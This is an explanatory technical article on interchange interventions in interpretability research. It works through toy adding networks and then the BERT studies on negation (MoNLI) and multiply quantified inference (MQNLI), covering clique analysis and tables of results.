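# Interchange interventions and interchange intervention accuracy

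## What it means to swap an internal value between two runs

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a trained neural network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with the corresponding values from its run on another input, and lets the computation finish. A hypothesis about what those values represent implies a particular output after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network gives that output.

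The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. A network that adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or all three in one step, and its answers would be the same in each case. Unlike a brain or an economy, a network is a closed system in which researchers can record and change every number. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this removes the usual obstacle to causal inference, variables that nobody can observe. It is still hard to find a simple description that is true of all those numbers.

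### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular network input are called its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Each entry in the vector is called a unit, or neuron.

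Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token at each layer. An activation therefore has an address, such as layer 4, token position 7. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, uses the word in this sense and calls the series of vectors at one position, one per layer, the residual stream. Two components update the vector at each layer. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

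h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

so that the vector at any layer is the sum of everything written to that position so far. This matters for swaps. Overwriting the vector at layer 4 and position 7 discards all that the first four layers had accumulated there, but it leaves the other positions alone, and attention in later layers can still fetch information from them.

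The network's last step turns its final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as a vocabulary token or a class label. The network's answer is normally the option with the highest logit, and the gap between two options' logits (the logit difference) shows how strongly the network favours one over the other.

### Causal models and overriding an equation

A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one equation per variable that fixes its value from the values of the others. The algorithm "add the first two numbers, then add the third" becomes a causal model with three equations:

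S₁ = x + y

w = z

S₂ = S₁ + w

On the input (1, 2, 3) the partial sum S₁ is 3, w is 3, and the output S₂ is 6.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the formal theory behind the method, defines intervening on a variable as replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose we set S₁ to 9 while the input is still (1, 2, 3). Then x and y are still 1 and 2, although they no longer add up to S₁, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Only S₁ and the values that depend on it change. Changing the input could not isolate S₁ in this way, because new values of x and y would also alter everything else that depends on them.

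A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, which are numerous and unlabeled, and its equations are the operations of its layers. Researchers call the simple algorithm the high-level model and its intermediate quantities, here S₁ and w, the high-level variables. A site is the part of the network whose value they replace, which can be one unit, a set of units, or the vector at one layer and token position. An alignment is a hypothesis that pairs each high-level variable with a site.

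### The swap, step by step

The swap requires two inputs. The researcher runs the network on the base input and replaces one of its internal values during that run. The replacement value comes from the network's run on the source input.

1. Run the network on the source input and record the value at the site.
2. Run the network on the base input, but put the recorded value at the site, and let all later layers compute as usual.
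3. Make the same swap in the high-level model, giving the variable the value it takes on the source input. The resulting output is the counterfactual label.
4. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual label.

The three equations can be solved without a source run, because we can type in a 9 directly. But the sites of real networks are large. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, worked with an image model whose vectors have 768 entries, and no one can say in advance which 768 numbers would mean "nine". Running the network on an input whose partial sum is 9 produces a suitable vector, even if we don't know how the network encodes that value.

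Taking the value from a real run also keeps the experiment interpretable. A vector that no input produces may correspond to nothing in the algorithm. This is a risk when researchers overwrite activations with zeros or with a perturbed copy of the original, as they sometimes do, according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab. In the formal theory, Geiger and colleagues give a meaning only to site values that some input produces.

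Papers use different terms for the same operation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, calls the source a "counterfactual input", and Huang and Chang call the base the "target".

### The adding network

Geiger and colleagues introduced their version of the method in 2021 with a network that takes three digits x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network stores x + y at a site L₁ and z at a site L₂, then adds them.

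If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), S₁ in the high-level model takes its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and the third number stays at 3, so the counterfactual label is 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base and replaces the value at L₁ with its value from the source run. The output has to be 12 to match the label. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source, so an output of 12 can't come from ignoring the swap or copying the source's answer.

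One such success is only one data point. Write C for the high-level model, N for the network, and a = (x, y, z) and a′ = (x′, y′, z′) for the base and source. The full hypothesis about L₁ is then the equality

C[S₁ ← a′](a) = N[L₁ ← a′](a) for all a and a′

in which the left side is always x′ + y′ + z. The arrow means "takes the value it has on". There are a thousand possible inputs, and hence a million ordered pairs. If the equality holds for all of them, and the matching equality holds for w and L₂, Geiger and colleagues conclude that C is a constructive abstraction of N. This is the technical term for a high-level model whose variables correspond to separate parts of a lower-level one, in such a way that interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

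A small network that passes is easy to build. Give it three hidden units and an output that adds the first two:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = z

h₃ = y + z

output = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

| Unit | Value on base (1, 2, 3) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x + y | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| h₂ = z | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| h₃ = y + z | 5 | 11 | 6 |

The swap at h₁ gives the required 12. The swap at h₂ gives 9, which is also what the algorithm gives when w takes its value from the source (1 + 2 + 6). The million pairs don't have to be run for this network, because after a swap at h₁, h₁ holds x′ + y′ and h₂ still holds z, so the output is x′ + y′ + z for any digits. A large trained network is too complicated for this algebra to be done by eye, so the pairs have to be run.

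The unit h₃ changes with the input like the others, but it is an inert site because its weight in the output is zero, so swapping it never changes the output. The formal definition of an alignment allows for such units. Geiger and colleagues require each high-level variable to have its own non-overlapping set of network variables. All other network variables, including h₃ here, go into a remainder that the high-level model ignores.

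An alignment also needs a mapping from the site's values to the variable's values. Researchers build it by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing the two values they get for each input. Sometimes this pairs one site value with two different variable values. For example, a site that held the total x + y + z would have the value 6 on both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2), but the partial sum S₁ is 3 on the first and 4 on the second, so the site cannot store S₁.

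### What one successful swap leaves open

The equality covers all pairs because some pairs can't distinguish a partial sum from the final answer. If the source is (4, 5, 3), its third digit equals the base's, and the counterfactual label is still 12. But a site that held the whole total would also produce 12, since 4 + 5 + 3 is 12. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the same site would produce 15, which doesn't match the label.

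A site can also pass without holding the sum of the first two digits if the swap leaves the algorithm's output unchanged. If the source is (2, 1, 9), its first two digits add up to 3, just as the base's do, so the algorithm's output stays at 6 after the swap. An inert site, which has no influence on the output, passes that test. Across all combinations of digits, x + y equals x′ + y′ in 670 of every 10,000 cases, so an inert site would pass on 6.7 percent of pairs. A site that held the total of all three digits would pass whenever the third digits match, which happens on 10 percent of pairs. Pairs on which the high-level model's output does change are called impactful pairs, and an inert site fails only on these.

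When the equality holds throughout, it supports the conclusions that the value at L₁ determines x + y and that later parts of the network use this value as the algorithm uses S₁. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the same standard for a competition on locating such variables in language models, where intervening on the variable should have the same effect as intervening on the network component.

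The site may also hold other information. Geiger and colleagues observe that the activation at L₁ could correlate with z, the third digit. But if the network used that information from L₁, the source's third digit would affect the answer after a swap, and the equality would fail for some pair with different third digits.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equality on every pair, so researchers report the proportion of successful swaps as a score. Researchers can also replace the values at several sites at once, taking each from a different source. In the small network above, taking h₁ from one source and h₂ from another gives the sum the algorithm requires.

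### Why reading a value out is not enough

Before interchange interventions, researchers studied the inside of networks with probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. If a probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

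Geiger and colleagues refute that inference with another three-unit adding network. On inputs (i, j, k) its hidden units and output are

u₁ = i + j

u₂ = i + j + k

u₃ = k

output = 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃

This network always gives the correct sum. The value of u₁ is i + j, so a probe on it recovers i + j perfectly with almost no training. A probe on u₃ recovers k just as well. Someone who relied on probes would conclude that the network stores i + j in u₁ and k in u₃, then adds them.

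The swaps contradict this hypothesis. With the same base and source as before, swapping u₁ changes it from 3 to 9 but leaves the output at 6, while the hypothesis predicts 12. Swapping u₃ also leaves the output at 6, while the hypothesis predicts 9. Swapping u₂ changes the output to 15, which matches neither prediction.

| Unit | Value on base (1, 2, 3) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping this unit |
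|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = i + j | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| u₂ = i + j + k | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| u₃ = k | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The network actually adds all three numbers in one step, and a high-level model with a single variable for the total, aligned with u₂, would pass on every pair. Only the intervention distinguishes the two networks, because they give identical answers on all thousand inputs and a probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first unit of both.

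The same mismatch occurs in trained networks, not just in an example with contrived weights and two idle units. Huang and Chang took a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, and trained it further to count black squares and rectangles on a blank background until it made no errors. They then copied activations between images with different numbers of objects (activation patching) and trained probes on the same kinds of token. In the final layers, probes could predict the count from a patch containing an object with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet copying that patch's activation from another image no longer changed the model's answer. This is partly because the classifier in such models takes its answer from a separate summary token, so a patch's activation near the end has little or no path left to the output.

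By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with about 90 percent accuracy, but swapping the token's value began to flip the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into the token after a middle-layer swap. If so, the network may still use the token, but its value in the middle layers does not yet determine the answer.

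Probes also erred in the other direction. They could only weakly decode the count from object patches in the middle layers, yet swapping one could change the answer from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 2. Another image shows why it helps to predict the new output as well as check for a change. One version contained a rectangle and two squares, and the other contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the first version into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, and never to 3. This shows that the site influences the answer. But if the site stored the number of objects in the image, the counterfactual label would be 3, and the swap never produced that answer.

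The experiment used only one trained model and 20 pairs of artificial images, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model. The study took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke its direction down into features, which are components of the activations extracted by another trained network. It then deleted some of these features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Deletions flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often when the features were chosen with the help of data on how active they were as when they were chosen only for lining up best with the probe. The probe therefore helped somewhat in finding the features that drove behaviour, but its weights alone did not identify them.

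### Two sites with the same importance score

Attribution methods avoid the main fault of probes because they measure influence on the output. They score how much each part of the network contributed to a particular answer. Integrated gradients, a well-known method, moves the values in a straight line from a baseline, often zero, to their actual level, averages how steeply the output responds along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled.

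Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds four digits to show what an attribution score leaves out. One unit holds the sum of the first two digits, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output is the sum of the two units. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7 and the output is 14. The output rises by exactly one for each unit of increase in either, so integrated gradients assigns 7 to both. These scores are correct, and Geiger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not regard the result as a flaw in the method. But the equal scores don't show that the two units add different pairs of digits.

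Swaps reveal the difference. Suppose the source is (1, 1, 5, 2), which differs from the base only in the first two digits. Swapping the unit for the first pair lowers the output from 14 to 9, while swapping the unit for the second pair leaves it at 14. An alignment specifies in advance which inputs a site should depend on and how later steps should use its value, and either claim can turn out to be false.

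To get that precision, the researcher must first guess an algorithm and then guess where in the network to look for it. Any unit, vector or set of units could be the site. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the number of possible alignments astronomically large, and recommends using probes and attribution scores to narrow them down. In the adding network, a researcher could use a low attribution score to rule out an idle unit and a probe to find where the partial sum is most likely stored, then test that location with swaps.

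## The first test, on lexical entailment and negation (2020)

The first interchange interventions came a year before the adding network. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, ran them on BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words. They wanted to know whether BERT handles the word "not" by a simple general rule or gets its answers some other way. In an earlier draft, *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models* (2020), they made stronger claims about the result.

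### Why "not" reverses entailment

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the correct label is neutral. "Pizza was served" entails "Food was served" because pizza is a kind of food. If the sentences are swapped, the label is neutral because the food might have been soup.

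Adding "not" reverses both answers. "Food was not served" entails "Pizza was not served", but the reverse doesn't hold, because there may still have been soup. Linguists call "not" downward monotone, which roughly means that A entails B exactly when not-B entails not-A.

Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of 2,678 such sentence pairs, called MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). They took sentences from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, and looked up a noun from each in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find more general or more specific nouns. They substituted these by hand, keeping only nouns that occur in SNLI's training data and make natural-sounding sentences. Each substitution gave two examples, one in each order, so exactly half of the examples are labeled entailment and half neutral. In 1,202 examples the noun falls under a "not", and in the other 1,476 it doesn't.

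### BERT's answers before and after fine-tuning

The researchers first took models trained on SNLI and tested them on the new examples. They compared BERT with older designs, including a BiLSTM, which reads each sentence word by word in both directions, and ESIM, which also matches words across the two sentences. BERT scored 94.4 percent on examples without "not" and 2.2 percent on examples with it. Guessing would give 50 percent, so BERT evidently used the relation between the nouns and almost always answered as if "not" were absent.

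The training data explain much of this. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, a dataset with about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the scores, apparently because few of them depend on how "not" affects entailment between general and specific nouns.

Geiger and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on negated MoNLI examples. They held out 200 examples about dogs, buildings, balls, cars and animals, and kept those nouns out of the 1,002 examples available for training. A model that had only memorised how particular noun pairs behave under "not" would fail on the held-out examples. According to scores that Geiger and colleagues presented in 2021, all three models did well, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI.

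| Model | SNLI (%) | MoNLI without "not" (%) | MoNLI with "not" (%) | SNLI after fine-tuning (%) | Held-out "not" examples after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

The draft gives 94.5 percent rather than 90.0 for BERT on the held-out examples. A BERT with no earlier training reached only 62.3 percent, while one trained to fill in missing words but not on SNLI reached 98.5 percent, so the knowledge about nouns seems to come from the general training.

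In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) found that BERT-style models score above 99 percent on several test sets after fine-tuning on the negated half of MoNLI or on its successor. Geiger and colleagues had designed the split so that, in their view, only a network that represents the relation between the nouns separately could pass it. They still called passing weak evidence of such a representation, because there is no formal link between the two.

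### INFER and its one variable

Their high-level model is a short algorithm called INFER, with a single high-level variable, lexrel (for "lexical relation"):

1. Set lexrel to the relation between the two nouns. It is "forward" if the premise has the more specific noun, as in pizza and food, and "reverse" if the premise has the more general one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", output the opposite of lexrel.
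3. Otherwise, output lexrel.

An output of "forward" corresponds to the label entailment and "reverse" to neutral. INFER labels every example in MoNLI correctly. If i is the base and j the source, its prediction for a swap is

INFER[lexrel ← j](i) = INFER(i), if lexrel(i) = lexrel(j)

INFER[lexrel ← j](i) = the opposite of INFER(i), if lexrel(i) ≠ lexrel(j)

Suppose the base has the premise "This is not a tree" and the hypothesis "This is not an elm". Its lexrel is "reverse", which "not" changes to "forward", so the label is entailment. The source has the premise "A pug runs" and the hypothesis "A dog runs". Its lexrel is "forward", and its label is also entailment. If we give the base the source's lexrel, "not" changes "forward" to "reverse", and the counterfactual label is neutral. BERT should then output neutral, which it doesn't output for either input alone, like the 12 in the adding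 network.

INFER does not fully account for negation, because it reverses the relation at most once. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) extended the negated half of MoNLI with sentences such as "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", in which two negations cancel out. After fine-tuning on general NLI data and MoNLI, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 100 percent when one negation applied to the noun and 8.9 percent when two did. INFER also fails when there are two. But when the negation applied to another part of the sentence, DeBERTa was usually right, while INFER would wrongly reverse the relation.

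### From 36 candidate sites to one

BERT might store lexrel anywhere, and in different places for different examples. To make the search manageable, Geiger and colleagues assumed the site is the same for every example and considered only three tokens: the noun in the premise, its counterpart in the hypothesis, and a summary token at the start of the input. With 12 layers, that leaves 36 possible sites.

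Probes hardly narrowed down the 36 candidate sites. The researchers trained a small linear probe at each site, along with a control probe trained on random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. The probes recovered lexrel accurately, and much better than the control, at every site except the first two layers of the summary token. They also recovered INFER's final output at 32 sites, so probing couldn't distinguish a site that stores the relation between the nouns from one that stores the answer.

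The researchers then ran a random sample of swaps at each site and chose the site where successful swaps clustered most, which was the layer-3 vector above the hypothesis noun. At that site, they ran a swap for every ordered pair of examples (2,678 × 2,678, or about 7.2 million). Doing this at every site would have taken about 258 million swaps, more than they could feasibly run.

They also ran the full set at one other site, the layer-11 vector above the same noun. Probes reached 99 percent accuracy at layer 3 and 100 percent at layer 11, with 72 and 71 percent on random labels. The two sites are nearly the same by this measure, but the search that found large groups of examples with consistent swaps at layer 3 found none at layer 11.

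### Subsets in which every swap agrees

If the layer-3 vector held lexrel for all of MoNLI, and BERT labelled every example correctly, all 7.2 million swaps would give the counterfactual label. Many did not, so Geiger and colleagues looked for subsets of MoNLI within which none failed. They treated the examples as points in a graph and joined two of them with a line if the swap gave the right label in both directions. A subset in which every point has a line to every other is called a clique. No known algorithm finds the largest clique in a big graph within reasonable time, so they used a greedy one, which takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back:

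1. For each example, count the lines that represent swaps that changed the output. Remove the example with the fewest, and repeat until every remaining example has at least α of them.
2. Remove the example with the fewest lines of any kind, and repeat until all the remaining ones are joined to each other.
3. Try values of α from 1 to 10 and keep the best result.

The first step is needed because a site that has no effect on the output would pass every swap in a subset whose examples all have the same lexrel. A subset therefore counts as evidence only if it contains both relations.

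The search found several subsets with no examples in common, the largest of which had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. (In the 2021 study of more complicated sentences, the size of the largest clique became the main measure.)

### What the chance estimate excludes

To judge these sizes, Geiger and colleagues imagined a site where a swap simply randomises BERT's answer, so that any two examples have a line between them with probability one half. With n = 2,678 examples, the expected number of cliques of size k is then

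C(n, k) × (1/2)^(k(k−1)/2)

The first factor counts the possible subsets of size k, and the second is the probability that all the pairs in one of them are joined. For k = 21 their product is about 10⁻¹¹, and the paper gives a bound of 10⁻⁸ for every size above 20. Because the formula counts every possible subset, it already accounts for the search having picked a favourable one. It also overestimates the probability of a chance result, since a pair is joined only if it succeeds in both directions, which coin flips would produce only a quarter of the time.

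So independent coin flips did not produce a subset of 98. But a site can have a regular effect on the output without storing lexrel, and the estimate has no bearing on that. Here are the labels that three kinds of site would produce, assuming that BERT labels the unmodified inputs correctly:

| Base (premise / hypothesis) | Source (premise / hypothesis) | Counterfactual label | Inert site | Site holding the final answer |
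|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a tree / not an elm | pug / dog | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| pug / dog | dog / pug | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| pug / dog | pizza / food | entailment | entailment | entailment |

The largest subset easily meets the requirement for both relations. This rules out an inert site, which could otherwise produce a subset of more than a thousand examples. Geiger and colleagues later showed the subset's noun pairs on a slide. About half go from specific to general, such as fly and insect or piano and instrument, and the rest go from general to specific, such as dog and husky or person and farmer. There are more than 2,000 ways to combine one example from each group, and the swaps gave the counterfactual label for all of them, in both directions. The site therefore has a consistent causal effect on the model's output for these examples.

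It is harder to exclude a site that holds BERT's final answer. Such a site would pass on any two sentences that both have "not" or both lack it, because the answer is the same as lexrel without "not" and the reverse of lexrel with it. It would fail only when one sentence has "not" and the other doesn't, as in the first row of the table, and the greedy search did not require a subset to contain both kinds. About half of the noun pairs on the slide, including all those about insects and locations, have a general noun that never occurs in MoNLI's negated half, so they must come from sentences without "not". The slide doesn't show whether any of the others come from negated sentences. If the site held the final answer throughout MoNLI, though, the search should have found subsets much larger than 98.

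Given these noun pairs, it is also possible that the site encodes nothing about the premise. In every pair on the slide, the hypothesis noun alone determines lexrel, which is "forward" for "insect", "location" or "thing" and "reverse" for "husky" or "tequila". A vector above that noun that recorded only whether the word is general or specific would pass every swap in the subset. Ruling this out would take examples in which the same hypothesis noun is the more general word in one pair and the more specific word in another, such as "dog" with the premise nouns "husky" and "animal".

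### How much of MoNLI the result covers

The largest subset contains 98 examples, or 3.7 percent of MoNLI, and the four together contain 245, or about 9 percent. The subsets account for an even smaller share of the swaps, since the largest gives only about 9,600 of the 7.2 million. Geiger and colleagues report the sizes of the subsets but not the overall share of swaps that succeeded.

The noun pairs in the largest subset involve only 13 of the 69 distinct "hyponyms" in MoNLI, whereas random samples of 98 examples consistently contained more than 30. ("Hyponyms" is the paper's term, but the words counted here are the general nouns, such as "person" and "insect".) So the site behaves like lexrel across a few families of nouns, but this result doesn't show one variable that works for all of them.

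On the 2021 slides, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a site that captured INFER perfectly would give one huge cluster. They suggest a different algorithm, which first checks which cluster an example belongs to and then uses a separate variable for that cluster (lexrel₁, lexrel₂ and so on). This fits the subsets better but loses much of what made INFER interesting, since a general rule about nouns shouldn't need a new variable for each group of them. In the draft, they had called the subsets "conclusive evidence" of a modular representation on those parts of MoNLI. The claim in the published version, that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of entailment and negation, is closer to what they found.

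They also give several reasons why the results don't rule out the variable being elsewhere in BERT. They ran the full set of swaps at very few sites. They assumed one site for all inputs, but BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. Whole vectors may be too coarse a unit, because lexrel could occupy part of one vector or parts of several. Researchers later tested this possibility on MoNLI with learned subspaces. The greedy search can also miss the largest clique, so even the layer-3 vector may work for more than 98 examples.

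## Testing a model of sentences with several quantifiers (2021)

INFER had a single high-level variable, and the evidence for it covered only a few families of nouns. In the 2021 study that introduced the adding network, Geiger and colleagues moved on to a task whose labels can be computed by an algorithm with more than a dozen intermediate quantities. They tested each quantity separately to find out whether BERT computes it.

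### Sentences with nine slots

The task comes from the MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI) dataset, described in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). Its sentences follow a template with nine slots: a quantifier, adjective and noun for the subject, then a negation, adverb and verb, then a quantifier, adjective and noun for the object. The quantifiers are "every", "some", "no" and "not every", and each noun, verb, adjective or adverb slot has a list of 100 words. The adjectives, adverb and negation are optional. A padding token fills any empty slot, so the slot for the object's adjective has the same position in every example.

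One pair has the premise "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" and the hypothesis "Some baker does not admit no idea". The correct label is entailment, because the premise means that at least one sad baker fairly admits every odd idea, and the hypothesis means that at least one baker admits some idea.

Two different nouns in the same slot always count as unrelated, so a network doesn't need to know that a pug is a dog, which MoNLI required. All the difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negations and modifiers interact. The template allows more than 10²⁶ different examples. Because about 98 percent of them are neutral, Geiger and colleagues sampled equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 33 percent.

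### How the natural logic tree finds the label

The high-level model is a version of natural logic, a system of inference that works directly on sentences rather than translating them into formulas. The version in MQNLI, which follows Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning, uses seven relations between two expressions X and Y:

| Relation | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | X and Y apply to the same things | couch, sofa |
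| Entailment | Every X is a Y, but not the reverse | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | Every Y is an X, but not the reverse | bird, crow |
| Negation | Nothing is both, and everything is one or the other | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | Nothing is both, and some things are neither | cat, dog |
| Cover | Some things are both, and nothing is neither | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | None of the above | hungry, hippo |

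The algorithm has the shape of a tree, with the words of both sentences at the bottom:

1. Compare the premise's word with the hypothesis's word in each slot.
2. Combine the results for adjective and noun into a relation between the two noun phrases, and do the same for adverb and verb.
3. Use the two object quantifiers to get the relation between the verb phrases, such as "eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread".
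4. Adjust that relation for any negation.
5. Use the two subject quantifiers to get the relation between the whole sentences.

At each quantifier step, a fixed table maps the relation between the smaller phrases to the relation between the larger ones. For example, the relation between "animal" and "dog" is reverse entailment, while the relation between "every animal" and "some dog" is entailment. This is because whatever is true of every animal is true of some dog, given MQNLI's assumption that no noun is empty. The relation between "some animal" and "every dog" is reverse entailment.

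The label is entailment if the final relation is equivalence or entailment, contradiction if it is negation or alternation, and neutral if it is any of the other three. Geiger and colleagues took the original labels from an automated theorem prover, and a simple learner that memorised the steps of the tree reproduced them without error.

### BERT's training and accuracy

The 2021 study used the hardest version of the dataset, in which the training set is the smallest that still includes every input each step of the tree can receive. A learner could learn every step from this set and apply them all to new sentences, but only if it is also given the correct relation at every node of the tree, not just the label of the whole sentence. In 2019 Geiger and colleagues therefore trained their networks on 11 pairs of subphrases per example, such as "stale bread" and "bread", in addition to the sentences.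 In 2021 they trained BERT and a BiLSTM to predict the relations between aligned phrases as well.

| Model | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 46.32 |
| Average of word vectors | 53.99 |
| CompTreeNN (wired in the shape of the tree) | 80.21 |
| CompTreeNTN (same, with a richer way of combining phrases) | 90.32 |
| BERT | 88.50 |
| BERT without pretraining | about 49.1 |
| BERT without subphrase labels | 54.51 |

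BERT was the first general-purpose network to do well on this version. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues compared it with CompTreeNN, which it beat, but not with CompTreeNTN, whose 2019 score was slightly higher than BERT's. The 95 percent interval for CompTreeNTN's score was plus or minus 2.71 points, so the two scores don't clearly differ.

The last row matters for interpreting the swaps because the subphrase labels are the values of the tree's intermediate variables. Without those labels, BERT did no better than a network that averages word vectors and ignores word order.

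### One node of the tree at a time

Geiger and colleagues tested separately whether BERT computes the relation at each node. For each test, they simplified the tree to a model with that relation as its only intermediate variable. For example, the model for the object noun phrase compares the two object phrases, then combines the result with the remaining words to get the label.

Take this base:

- Premise: "Every baker eats some stale bread"
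- Hypothesis: "No baker eats some bread"

The relation between "stale bread" and "bread" is entailment, and the label is contradiction. The source input has the premise "Every professor sells every book" and the hypothesis "Every professor sells every old book". The relation between "book" and "old book" is reverse entailment, and the label is entailment.

If the base gets the source's object relation, its label should be the label for "Every baker eats some bread" and "No baker eats some stale bread". These sentences can both be true, since the bakers might eat only fresh bread, but neither follows from the other. The counterfactual label is therefore neutral, which differs from the labels of both the base and the source.

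Write C for the simplified tree model, R for the relation at the chosen node, N for BERT, L for the site, and e and e′ for the base and source. The pair is successful if

C[R ← e′](e) = N[L ← e′](e)

and impactful if

C[R ← e′](e) ≠ C(e)

so the bakers and professors are an impactful pair. If the base and source have the same relation at the node, the pair is never impactful.

Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. Each example can serve as base or source, which gives a million ordered pairs for every site. They limited each node's candidate sites to the vectors above the node's words and above BERT's special tokens for the start of the input and the boundary between sentences. The object noun phrase, for example, has four words, an adjective and a noun in each sentence. BERT has 12 layers, so this still left dozens of sites per node, and they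 ran all million swaps at each.

### Why a clique is an exact abstraction

As in 2020, they joined two examples in a graph if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest clique, a set in which every pair of examples is joined.

Suppose there are only five examples, with these results:

| Base | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
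| A | success | success | success | success | failure |
| B | success | success | success | success | failure |
| C | success | success | success | success | success |
| D | success | success | failure | success | success |
| E | failure | failure | failure | success | success |

Every entry on the diagonal is a success because swapping a value for itself leaves the network's output unchanged, and that output is correct for every example.

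The lines in this graph are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and D–E. No line connects C and D because the swap fails when D is the base and C is the source, although it succeeds the other way round. The largest cliques are therefore {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}.

If the inputs are restricted to A, B and C, any of the three can be the base and any can be the source, which gives nine possible swaps. The network gives the counterfactual label in all nine, so the equality for a successful pair holds for every e and e′ in the set, which is exactly what the definition of abstraction requires. Conversely, if the equality holds for all pairs in a set, every two members are joined. If D were added, 15 of the 16 swaps would succeed, but the abstraction would no longer be exact.

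Geiger and colleagues preferred the largest clique to a count of successful swaps because of this strictness, and they considered the count less well grounded in the theory. The strictness also makes clique size hard to interpret as a success rate. In the toy example, 14 of the 20 swaps between different examples succeed (70 percent), while the largest clique contains three of the five examples (60 percent). Two networks with the same success rate can have cliques of very different sizes, depending on whether the failures involve a few examples or are spread over all of them. Later work replaced clique size with interchange intervention accuracy, which again counts successful swaps.

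They also required the clique to contain at least one impactful pair, which excludes inert sites. But one is a low threshold for a large clique. A clique of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs, and its size doesn't show how many of them are impactful.

### Clique sizes by node

For each node, Geiger and colleagues reported the largest clique found at any of the candidate sites, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples:

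| Node | BERT (%) | BiLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjective | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject quantifier | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Verb phrase with negation | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Verb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Adverb and verb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object noun | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Adverb | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Object quantifier | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Subject adjective | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7 | 1.0 |
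| Subject noun | 5.5 | 1.2 |

BERT's largest clique has 383 examples, and its site is the layer-4 vector above the premise's object adjective. Across those examples, this vector always has the effect that the relation between the two object phrases should have. If the vector really stores that relation, attention must have brought in information from the hypothesis by layer 4, because one of the two phrases is in the hypothesis.

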